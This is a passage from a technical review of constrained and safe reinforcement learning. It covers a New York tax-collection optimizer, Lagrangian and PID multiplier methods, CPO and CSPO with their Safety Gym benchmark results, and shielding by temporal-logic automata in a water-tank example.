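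Revenue grew faster than usual after the system started, but these figures compare one year with another, without a control group. Miller and colleagues discuss several other changes that happened around the same time and argue that these should have held revenue down. In 2009, banks had begun matching their account holders against the state's list of debtors, which produced a burst of new levies that the department did not expect to repeat. In 2010, the call center was short of staff until October, and the economy was still weak. The department had forecast growth of only 3 percent.

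They do not mention that the state offered a discount on old tax debts in early 2010. Flanagan (2010), a state senator, announced in *Senator Flanagan Making Residents Aware Of State Tax Program* that debtors could pay with reduced penalties and interest between January 15 and March 15. In *Tax amnesty efforts not working*, the radio station WNBZ (2010) quoted an Associated Press report that the state expected about $50 million from the program, not the $250 million it had hoped for. Empire Government Strategies (2010), a lobbying firm, later put the total at $45 million in *Bungling New York State Bureaucrats Fumble $200+ Million in Lost Revenues*. It is unclear whether the $83 million includes this money. If it includes $50 million that would not otherwise have come in, the remaining growth is 3.3 percent, which is normal for the department. This is the worst case for the system, since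 some of those debtors would probably have paid anyway.

The figures for individual actions are more encouraging. Revenue per warrant rose by 22 percent while the number of warrants fell by 9 percent, and revenue per levy rose by 11 percent while levies fell by 3 percent. Total revenue from warrants therefore grew by about 11 percent, which can't be explained just by dropping the least promising warrants, since that would raise the average but not the total. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a short summary with the same title as their earlier paper, add that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. An outside change that made debtors more able to pay could still have produced the same pattern.

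The department could have settled much of this by handling a random sample of cases the old way for a year. The system could run two models side by side until one proved better. The published revenue figures do not come from such a test, and people from IBM and the department wrote the articles that report them. The trade magazine Government Technology repeats the $83 million figure in *New York State Pursues Delinquent Taxes*, but attributes it to an IBM announcement.

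### Who wrote the rules

A project team of 5 to 15 people represented the system's users at the department. They checked the rules and the resulting allocations and oversaw the setting of staff limits. Neither Abe and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues report how many mistakes the team found.

The checking mattered because the optimizer maximized only revenue and treated any action that the rules did not forbid as permitted. The law also requires the department to give debtors a prominent written notice before it collects by levy, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Tax Law Section 3016*. If nobody had turned that requirement into a rule or built it into another part of the process, the revenue data would not have revealed the omission. The rules also depended on accurate records, since a rule against writing to invalid addresses has no effect on an address that the database wrongly lists as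 valid.

Human agents could catch some errors but not most, because each week the system handled over 30,000 automated collection actions and passed about 8,000 pieces of work to people.

The learner can update its revenue estimates from new data, but someone has to rewrite the legal rules when the law changes. Abe and colleagues' expectation that the system would adapt to changing conditions without much extra labor is therefore fair for the estimates but not for the rules. In its 2013–14 budget, New York allowed the department to garnish wages without first filing a warrant. The law firm Hodgson Russ described the change to its clients, and it is now section 174-c of the tax law, *Service of income execution without filing a warrant*. Any rule that made garnishment wait for a warrant was then stricter than the law, and the optimizer would have kept applying it until someone rewrote it.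 Even then, the learner would have had little basis for estimating the value of garnishment without a warrant, because the old records would have contained no lawful examples of it.

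## Simulated robots: learning to stay within a cost budget by trial and error

A robot learning to walk starts without anything like Arizona's estimates of how fast roads wear out or New York's million records of past collection cases. Nobody has written down the probability that a given set of motor commands will tip it over. Its state is a list of sensor readings that almost never repeats exactly, so a linear program would have no finite set of shares to solve for. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network as the policy, which turns sensor readings into probabilities of motor commands. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, in small steps toward whatever worked in the latest runs.

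The expected cost of such a policy has no usable formula either, so the designer has to run the robot and count the violations. As a result, the robot usually breaks the rules for a while before it learns to follow them.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for studying this problem, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Of its three robots, Point slides around on a plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. Each robot can have one of three tasks, which are reaching a goal, pressing the right button among several, or pushing a box into a goal area. Depending on the task, it must also stay out of marked circles on the floor (hazards) and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.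 The layout changes at random before each episode, so memorizing a path doesn't help. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter combine into 18 environments with constraints.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during it and 0 otherwise. The budget in the main experiments is an average of 25 per episode, without discounting, so a robot may act unsafely in up to 2.5 percent of its steps on average.

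This single count treats 25 steps of brushing against a vase the same as 25 steps of colliding with a gremlin. A limit on the average also allows some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports results for a car trained to reach a goal with an adjustable penalty. Its cost averaged about 17 per training episode but was 51 or more in a tenth of the episodes.

The list of costs is also incomplete in places. The easier goal-reaching tasks contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, so training doesn't discourage the robot from hitting it. New York's optimizer would likewise not have accounted for any law that nobody had turned into a rule. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the costs. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do rewards. They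 also conjecture that a rule against striking people would carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. That seems plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

### Adjusting the price during training

The Lagrangian method trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and changes $\lambda$ as it goes. After each batch of episodes (30 of them for Point and Car), the algorithm improves the policy a little at the current price. It also compares the batch's average cost $\hat J_c$ with the budget $d$ and sets

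$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises when the robot is over budget and falls when it is under. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, compares the multiplier to a fine that a self-driving car pays for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

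The price can cycle instead of settling, as it does for the delivery robot from the background section, whose two routes tie at a price of 6. Suppose the robot perfectly learns the best policy for the current price in each round, and $\eta=1$. At a price of 5.9 it always takes the fast route, whose cost of 1 is 0.75 over budget, so the price rises to 6.65. Now the slow route is better. The robot is 0.25 under budget in each of the next three rounds, so the price falls to 6.4, 6.15 and then 5.9, where the cycle restarts.

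Over each cycle of four rounds, the robot's average cost is 0.25 and its average reward is 5.5, exactly matching the best constrained policy, but the robot doesn't use that policy in any single round. If training stops after a fast round, the finished robot uses four times its budget on every trip. If it stops after a slow round, the robot is safe but earns 1.5 less reward than the best constrained policy. A smaller $\eta$ keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 6, but the robot still switches between the same two policies.

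The average comes out right for a simple reason. The price changes each round by $\eta$ times the excess cost, so adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

As long as the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the budget has an upper bound that shrinks toward zero as training continues. This bound doesn't apply to the last policy on its own. A designer could store every policy and draw one at random before each trip, but this means keeping hundreds of networks, some of which go far over budget. Averaging the networks' weights isn't equivalent to drawing a policy at random.

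### Zero duality gap

This flipping is compatible with strong duality, also called a zero duality gap, which means that the dual value equals the best constrained reward. In 2019 Paternain and three coauthors proved that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning, even with continuous states and actions. The proof requires bounded rewards and some policy that meets every limit with room to spare. Strong duality holds because randomization again makes the set of achievable rewards and costs convex, although the problem looks nonconvex when written in terms of the policy.

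A network cannot represent every policy, so a duality gap can reappear. If the delivery robot had to use one route for all its trips, its best feasible reward would be 4, while the dual value would still be 5.5. Paternain and coauthors also showed that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the approximation error and to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

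Alternating updates of policy and multiplier can fail to converge to the solution of the CMDP even under strong duality, although Kushwaha and colleagues write that they converge. Strong duality holds for the delivery robot, but its policy never settles. The duality theorem guarantees that the right multiplier exists, but at that multiplier, which is 6 for the robot, the all-fast policy scores as well as the one-in-four mixture. The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best policy for each multiplier, whereas a real training run takes a few gradient steps and may get stuck.

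Noise in the measured cost makes the penalty even harder to set. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, more than a fifth of the Safety Gym budget. The algorithm will then often raise the penalty when the policy meets the limit, or lower it when the policy exceeds the limit.

### Damping the oscillation

A network changes gradually instead of jumping from one route to the other. Suppose each update changes $p$, the probability of the fast route, by $0.1\,(6-\lambda)$ and $\lambda$ by $0.4\,(p-0.25)$. $\lambda$ rises as long as $p$ is above the right value, 0.25, so $\lambda$ is near its peak when $p$ returns to that value, and $p$ keeps falling. The two cycle about every 32 updates. Because each responds to the other's previous value, the swings grow by 87 percent per cycle until $p$ reaches 0 or 1.

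Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain this pattern using control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, so using it to adjust the policy is a form of what engineers call integral control. A heater controlled this way would set its power by how cold the room had been all day, so it would keep running after the room was warm.

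They add two terms to the price. A proportional term responds to the current excess, and a derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. With the integral, these make up PID control, a standard method in industry. To see what the proportional term does, treat the updates as continuous and let $p$ change at the rate $6-\lambda$. Then

$$\ddot p+\beta\,\dot p+\alpha\,(p-0.25)=0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the integral and proportional terms. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and $\beta$ is the friction. With $\beta=0$ the weight swings forever. In the step-by-step version above, adding $2\,(p-0.25)$ to the price makes the swings shrink by 94 percent per loop instead of growing.

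Stooke and colleagues show the same contrast on a task where Doggo presses buttons, with a cost budget of 200. Cost and multiplier swung throughout training with the ordinary update, but the swings largely died out with PID control. They also propose a way to make tuning less dependent on the units of reward and cost. Without it, multiplying all of the delivery robot's rewards by ten would raise the correct multiplier from 6 to 60, and the simple method with $\eta=1$, starting from zero, would need 80 rounds over budget to reach it instead of 8.

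They claimed the best results on Safety Gym at the time, but *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

A proof that the policies themselves settle down, and not only their average, is known as a last-iterate result. One standard way to get one is to give the policy a small bonus for randomness, so that each price has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the price. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability

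$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-6)/0.1}}.$$

When it starts again from a price of 5.9 with $\eta=0.5$, its successive policies have $p$ equal to 0.73, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.249. The price settles at about 6.11, and the last policy is correct. In larger problems, the bonus also shifts the solution slightly.

This calculation assumes that the robot finds the best policy for each price. Guarantees for neural networks are weaker. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proves that for a fixed price, the smallest gradient among $T$ policy updates shrinks as $T$ grows. A small gradient means that the policy is near a point where training would stop, which need not be the best policy. The update with the smallest gradient also may not be the last one.

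### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) accounts for the budget directly in each update, without waiting for a penalty to build up. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the first general method for training neural networks with a guarantee that the constraints are nearly met at every update.

The difficulty is to predict a new policy's cost before running it. CPO estimates it from runs of the current policy $\pi_k$:

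$$J_c(\pi)\;\approx\;J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as $\pi_k$ usually would. The estimate uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, so it doesn't account for the different places a robot will reach if it drives faster. This doesn't matter for very small changes because the value and the gradient are both exact at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for this kind of estimate.

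CPO therefore keeps the changes small. It measures the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policies within a distance $\delta$ of the current one make up the trust region. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes the simplification that makes each update practical: a linear approximation of both the reward and the cost, and a quadratic one of the divergence. With $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$ as the change in the weights, the update solves

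$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+b^\top\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ is the matrix in the quadratic approximation. With only one cost limit, this problem is easy to solve even for a network with thousands of weights.

On the route example with $\delta=0.01$, a robot that starts with $p=0.1$ moves to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.248 and stops at 0.25, where the budget binds. If the robot starts at 0.5, no policy in the trust region meets the budget, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. Three such steps bring $p$ down to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and an ordinary step then reaches 0.25. Both runs end at the right policy without any flipping, but this problem has only one decision and no later states to mispredict.

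For longer problems, Achiam and colleagues bound the damage that the approximation can do. If each update solves its problem without the further linear and quadratic approximations, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the worst state. The denominator has one factor of $1-\gamma$ because costs add up over time, and another because a changed action also changes the states that follow.

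With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the permitted excess is $0.1414\times0.99/0.0001$, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. The permitted excess is about 14 times that maximum, so the bound rules out nothing. Even with a budget of zero, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.07 for the bound to rule anything out. Limiting the excess to 2.5 with $\epsilon=1$ would require a trust region about 300,000 times smaller.

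Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that adds a safety margin to the estimated cost, which keeps every policy within the cost budget if the first one is. They then replace it with the trust region because the margin would allow only tiny steps, and the policy would hardly improve. This guarantee therefore doesn't apply to CPO itself, so the evidence for CPO has to come from experiments.

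### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues ran that experiment on Safety Gym. They compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and with Lagrangian versions of both. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO. Excess cost is how far the finished policy's cost goes over the budget of 25.

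| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess, but CPO removed only about 40 percent. This reversed the finding of the 2017 paper; Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to CPO's approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. In 2024, *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* still cited the 2017 paper to describe CPO as generally better than Lagrangian methods at enforcing constraints.

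The comparison has some weaknesses, because Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand, repeated each run only three times, and left out a part of the original CPO that predicted failures. On the Doggo tasks, the Lagrangian methods kept the robots within the limit, but their rewards were only 0 and 5 percent of PPO's because the robots did almost none of the task. Doggo learned to walk well without the constraint, and the simpler Point robot earned a reasonable reward within the limit, so the difficulty was in learning to walk and stay within the limit at the same time.

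### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers have since built larger collections on the same foundation, including *GUARD* and Safety-Gymnasium, both from 2023. Safety-Gymnasium has navigation tasks like those from 2019, as well as walking robots with speed limits. Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 methods on nine of its tasks, five times each, with a cost budget of 25.

Their own method, CSPO, adds a second correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over budget. In their notation the effective price is

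$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{[g(\theta)]_+}{\lVert\nabla g(\theta_k)\rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the excess cost and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The numerator acts like the proportional term in PID control. The denominator makes the correction weaker where a small change in the weights has a large effect on cost, since a strong push there would overshoot.

The table gives reward and cost on five of the tasks. C-TRPO, a 2025 variant of the trust-region approach, reshapes the region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies.

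| Task | CPO | PPO with multiplier | PPO with PID | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Point, buttons | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Car, goal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car, buttons | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
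| Ant, speed limit | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |

CPO looks much better here than in 2019. It exceeded the cost limit only slightly on the two goal tasks and stayed well within it on Ant, a four-legged walker. The software, tuning and tasks all differ from those in 2019, so these numbers don't show which change helped. C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five walking and swimming tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks. A region that contains only safe policies in theory may contain unsafe ones when the cost estimates are wrong.

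PID control did well on Ant but earned less than a third of the ordinary multiplier's reward on both goal tasks. A method that damps oscillation on one task can evidently limit the robot's performance on another, at least with the settings used here.

CSPO is the only one of these five methods to keep its cost under 25 on all nine tasks in the table. But Belouadah and colleagues designed it, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for walking robots and 0.3 for navigation. They also write that it consistently achieves the best rewards on the walking tasks, which is wrong for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where its reward was 2,008 and PID control's was 2,798 within the same limit.

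These figures are averages over the last 100 rounds of training. As with the delivery robot, the average can meet the budget even if some of the policies in it do not. To account for this, Belouadah and colleagues also count how often each method goes over budget in the last 70 percent of training and how long it takes to recover. CSPO still went over budget, but less often than most methods, and it recovered quickly. For a simulated humanoid, it recovered in about two rounds where cost responded weakly to the weights and about six where cost responded strongly.

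### Several budgets at once

All these experiments use a single budget. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one count, so a robot can use the whole budget on the most harmful kind. Separate budgets would prevent that, and in principle they require only one multiplier each. Belouadah and colleagues write out this version of CSPO but leave it to future work.

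The updates can conflict. A robot might dodge a gremlin by driving into a hazard, in which case the gremlin and hazard multipliers push the weights in opposite directions. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) identifies such conflicts as a weakness of methods that enforce several limits on one shared network. It also notes that Lagrangian methods train for fixed budgets, so changing a budget means training again. If the delivery robot's budget rose from 0.25 to 0.5 after training, it would still take the fast route on only one trip in four.

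Their alternative learns from recorded runs, without new trial and error. The network receives the remaining budget for each kind of cost as an input, and each step's cost is subtracted from the matching budget. This is state augmentation again, which lets users set new budgets without retraining. The network also needs a target for future reward, and a target that is too high leads to violations. CORMA therefore trains a separate predictor for each constraint to estimate how much reward is realistic under that budget, then combines the predictions.

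Ni and colleagues first tested an older method of this type, a transformer that takes budgets as inputs. It violated limits severely when given combinations of budgets that the recorded data did not cover. Replacing the transformer with a faster design helped, but the network still failed to meet all the limits when several budgets changed at once. They report that CORMA generalizes better to new combinations, though better results on test tasks do not guarantee that it will meet the limits. Because the network has inputs only for the costs that its designers chose before training, a user can change a budget afterwards but cannot add a new kind of cost this way.

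### Violations during training

A finished policy can meet its budget even after many violations during training. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but every one matters when a robot learns in a real factory. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies nevertheless report only the final policy's reward and cost.

Ray and colleagues proposed measuring safety throughout training by dividing the total cost by the number of steps. A rate of 0.025 means that training episodes met the budget of 25 on average. They acknowledge that this measure does not distinguish steady runs from unstable ones. A robot that alternates between episodes costing 0 and 50 has the same rate as one whose episodes always cost 25. Even staying on budget allows many unsafe steps. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly on budget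 throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues doubt that the standard methods can reduce this number much. These methods use only fresh experience and no model of the world, so the simulated robot must keep having accidents to learn what causes them.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) pursue a stricter goal in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They want the finished policy to stay safe at every step, not only on average. They report almost no violations in tests of their trained policies on simulated control tasks. Their proof applies once learning has converged, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

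Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the average-cost limit but require the policy used in every training episode to meet it. Their algorithm draws many possible models of how the robot moves, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts only policies that stay within the limit in all of them. It also makes the robot visit situations where the models' predictions differ. As data accumulate, the models become more alike, so the algorithm can accept more policies.

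The guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the designers start with a rough model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every possibility within that limit. Vignola and colleagues argue that without such knowledge nobody could certify any policy as safe. The delivery robot's designers, for example, would have to know before its first trip that the slow route avoids people. The proof may also require a very large number of sampled models. The researchers used far fewer in practice and found that this was enough, so the evidence for the practical version comes from its test runs, which included real hardware.

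## A water tank: rules that span several steps, enforced by blocking actions

A designer who has even a rough model of the environment before training starts can use it to block violations instead of penalizing the learner for them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends in an unknown way on how full the tank is. Each second the agent chooses whether the inlet valve is open or closed, and it has to learn which water levels use the least energy.

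The tank holds 100 liters. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

Checking the valve rule requires looking at several seconds together. Either valve position is allowed on its own, but switching from closed to open and straight back breaks the rule. The two requirements also interact. Opening the valve at 97 liters breaks neither of them at the time, but it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 liters and overflow the tank. A cost function that counts overflows stays at zero until the water spills, and by then the agent could have prevented the spill only by closing the valve too early, which breaks the valve rule.

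### Rules about time as formulas

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". $G$ means "at every step", $X$ means "at the next step" and $F$ means "now or at some later step". The overflow rule is

$$G(\text{level}<100),$$

or in words, the level is below 100 at every step. A matching formula keeps the level above 0. The valve rule takes more work:

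$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A fourth formula states the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

LTL can also express goals, such as $F(\text{level}>50)$, which means that the tank is more than half full at some point. This kind of shield cannot enforce that formula, because no finite run breaks it. A tank that has stayed low so far could still fill later. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use only safety formulas, for which every violation is final after some finite number of steps. Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety formula. If the rule is "more than half full within ten minutes" and the tank has not reached that level by then, the rule has been broken for good. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray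 (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules throughout learning in simulations, including periodic recharging and visits to a region within a set time.

Wachi and colleagues compare only constraint forms that set numerical limits. They leave out temporal logic, though they consider it a useful way to bring human knowledge into reinforcement learning.

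### Recording progress with an automaton

A program can check the valve rule by tracking only the current setting and how many more seconds that setting has to last. There are six possible conditions: open with two seconds to go, open with one to go, open and free to switch, and the same three for closed. An automaton consists of a list of conditions like this and the moves between them. Switching too early leads to an error condition, and the valve rule holds as long as the automaton never enters it.

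Software can build an automaton like this from any LTL safety formula. Pairing the automaton's conditions with the tank's levels gives a larger set of states, in which the rule about history becomes a ban on certain states. This is state augmentation, as with the warrant count in New York's tax system, except that here software determines what to record about the past.

Each added rule multiplies the number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues have 602 states, which fits six valve conditions times 100 water levels, plus two special states. A second valve with the same rule would bring the total to about 3,600.

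### Working backward from the forbidden states

In a smaller tank, the level must never be 0 or 10. An open valve raises the level by 1 per step, a closed valve lowers it by 1, and each new setting must last three steps. If the agent opens a closed valve at level 7, the next two levels, 8 and 9, are allowed, but the third is 10. The agent must therefore not open the valve at 7. It may open the valve at 6, because the level reaches only 9 before the valve can close again.

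A computer can find all such cases by starting with the allowed states and repeatedly deleting those that offer no safe way to continue:

$$W_0=\text{allowed states},\qquad W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that might follow action $a$. The small tank has 9 allowed levels and 6 valve conditions, so $W_0$ has 54 states.

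| Round | Deleted near the top | Deleted near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 9, open, one or two steps to go | Level 1, closed, one or two steps to go |
| 2 | Level 8, open, two steps to go | Level 2, closed, two steps to go |
| 3 | None | None |

Since the third round deletes nothing, the agent can obey both rules forever from any of the 48 remaining states. Alshiekh and colleagues call this set the winning region, because they treat the problem as a game against an environment that picks the worst possible flows. The shield permits an action only if every state that might follow is in the winning region. Opening the valve at level 7 leads to "level 8, open, two steps to go", which the second round deleted, so the shield blocks that action. The shield blocks closing an open valve at level 3 for the same reason.

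The computation can also delete everything. If the only allowed levels were 1, 2 and 3, opening the valve even at level 1 would take the water to 4, and no policy could keep both rules. The designer would find this out before training, whereas with a Lagrange multiplier the conflict would appear only as a penalty that keeps rising.

In the full-sized tank the flows are uncertain, so the computation must assume the worst case. Opening the valve may add 6 liters in three seconds, so the shield blocks it above 93 liters. After the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 liters before the valve can open again, so the shield allows closing only when the tank holds at least 4 liters. Opening at 94 liters would often be safe because some water usually flows out, but the shield blocks it because that outflow isn't guaranteed.

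*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) similarly distinguishes states that meet the constraints now from states from which the agent will keep meeting them. In that paper, the second set depends on the agent's current policy, so it changes during learning. The winning region instead includes every state from which some policy could keep the rules, whether or not the agent has learned that policy.

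### Adding the shield to the learning process

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, much as New York's rules engine did for each tax case. It can also check the action after the agent chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can have the agent record either a punishment for that action or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent doesn't learn to avoid unsafe actions, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps correcting them. Even with punishment, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

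The shield and the environment together form another ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, provided the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement actions consistently. Shielding has no multiplier to tune, and the agent does not cycle between being too cautious and too risky. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only when it has to, because some environment that fits the model would make a violation possible whatever the agent did next.

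### Four experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. For the water tank, they invented an energy curve with several local minima and trained two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with and without a shield. All versions found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in significantly less time. Computing the shield took less than a second.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had a moving opponent to avoid. The other had bombs, and the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps, another rule that depends on history. Only robots without a shield received negative rewards. In the grid with bombs, the researchers also tried a robot with no shield and a large penalty for unsafe actions. It never reached the highest reward, while the shielded robot and the one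 with an ordinary penalty did.

In the third test, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster than without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. The last test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The agent followed both rules and scored about the same as without a shield.

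The shielded agent learned faster in the grid worlds partly because it updated its estimates for up to four actions at once, while the unshielded agent updated only one. The shielded agent could rank up to three actions, and the shield ran the first safe one. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

These were also easy conditions for a shield. The grid world models were exact because the researchers built the grids. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

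### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof that a shielded agent never breaks the rules depends on a correct model of what the environment might do. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen. If the inlet pipe could deliver 2.5 liters per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 liters could take the level to 100.5.

If the shield observes something that the model excludes, it permits every action from then on. The agent only has to behave correctly in environments that fit the model, so the game counts as won. A real installation would need an alarm or a safe default for this case.

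The shield also needs accurate sensor readings. If the gauge reads 3 liters too low, the agent can open the valve when the tank actually holds 96 liters and overflow it without the shield blocking any action.

The rules must also be complete. None of the four formulas reserves hot water for the morning, so if keeping the tank nearly empty uses the least energy, the agent may do that all day.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, but they argue that this is unavoidable because there is otherwise no way to know which actions are safe in which situations. The need for a model is still the main obstacle almost a decade later. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the theory of shielding well but seldom applied it, in part because it takes considerable expertise to build a good model, one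 that leaves out irrelevant detail. To address this, the paper presents software that adds shields to a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to learn the missing model from samples. It estimates a range for each transition probability and builds a shield that works for the worst values in those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield can permit more actions and the agent's reward rises. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible, which takes over when the agent's choice looks too risky. One version needs no model. Both methods give probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than the water tank's, but they apply where nobody can write down the flows in advance.

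### Turning a formula into a cost

A designer can also convert a formula into an ordinary cost and go back to the methods of the previous section. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking*, charge a cost for every step at which a condition fails. An episode's total cost is then zero exactly when the condition held throughout. The requirement is

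$$\Pr(\text{total cost}=0)\ge p,$$

which in their experiments must hold with a confidence of 98 percent. The probability $p$ allows for bad luck in the environment, while the confidence allows for having seen only a limited number of episodes.

To calculate the confidence, they treat every success rate as equally likely at first, then update on whether each episode kept or broke the rule. Reaching 98 percent confidence takes 24 clean episodes in a row for $p=0.85$ and 389 for $p=0.99$. No number of clean episodes is enough for $p=1$, the level of safety that a shield with a correct model provides from the first step.

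During training, the confidence $c$ also sets the weight on reward,

$$\lambda=\frac{\max(0,\;c-0.98)}{0.02},$$

and cost has weight $1-\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is a weight on reward, so unlike the Lagrange multiplier it falls when the agent should be more careful.) At a confidence of 98 percent or less, the agent works only on reducing cost. At 99 percent, reward and cost have equal weight.

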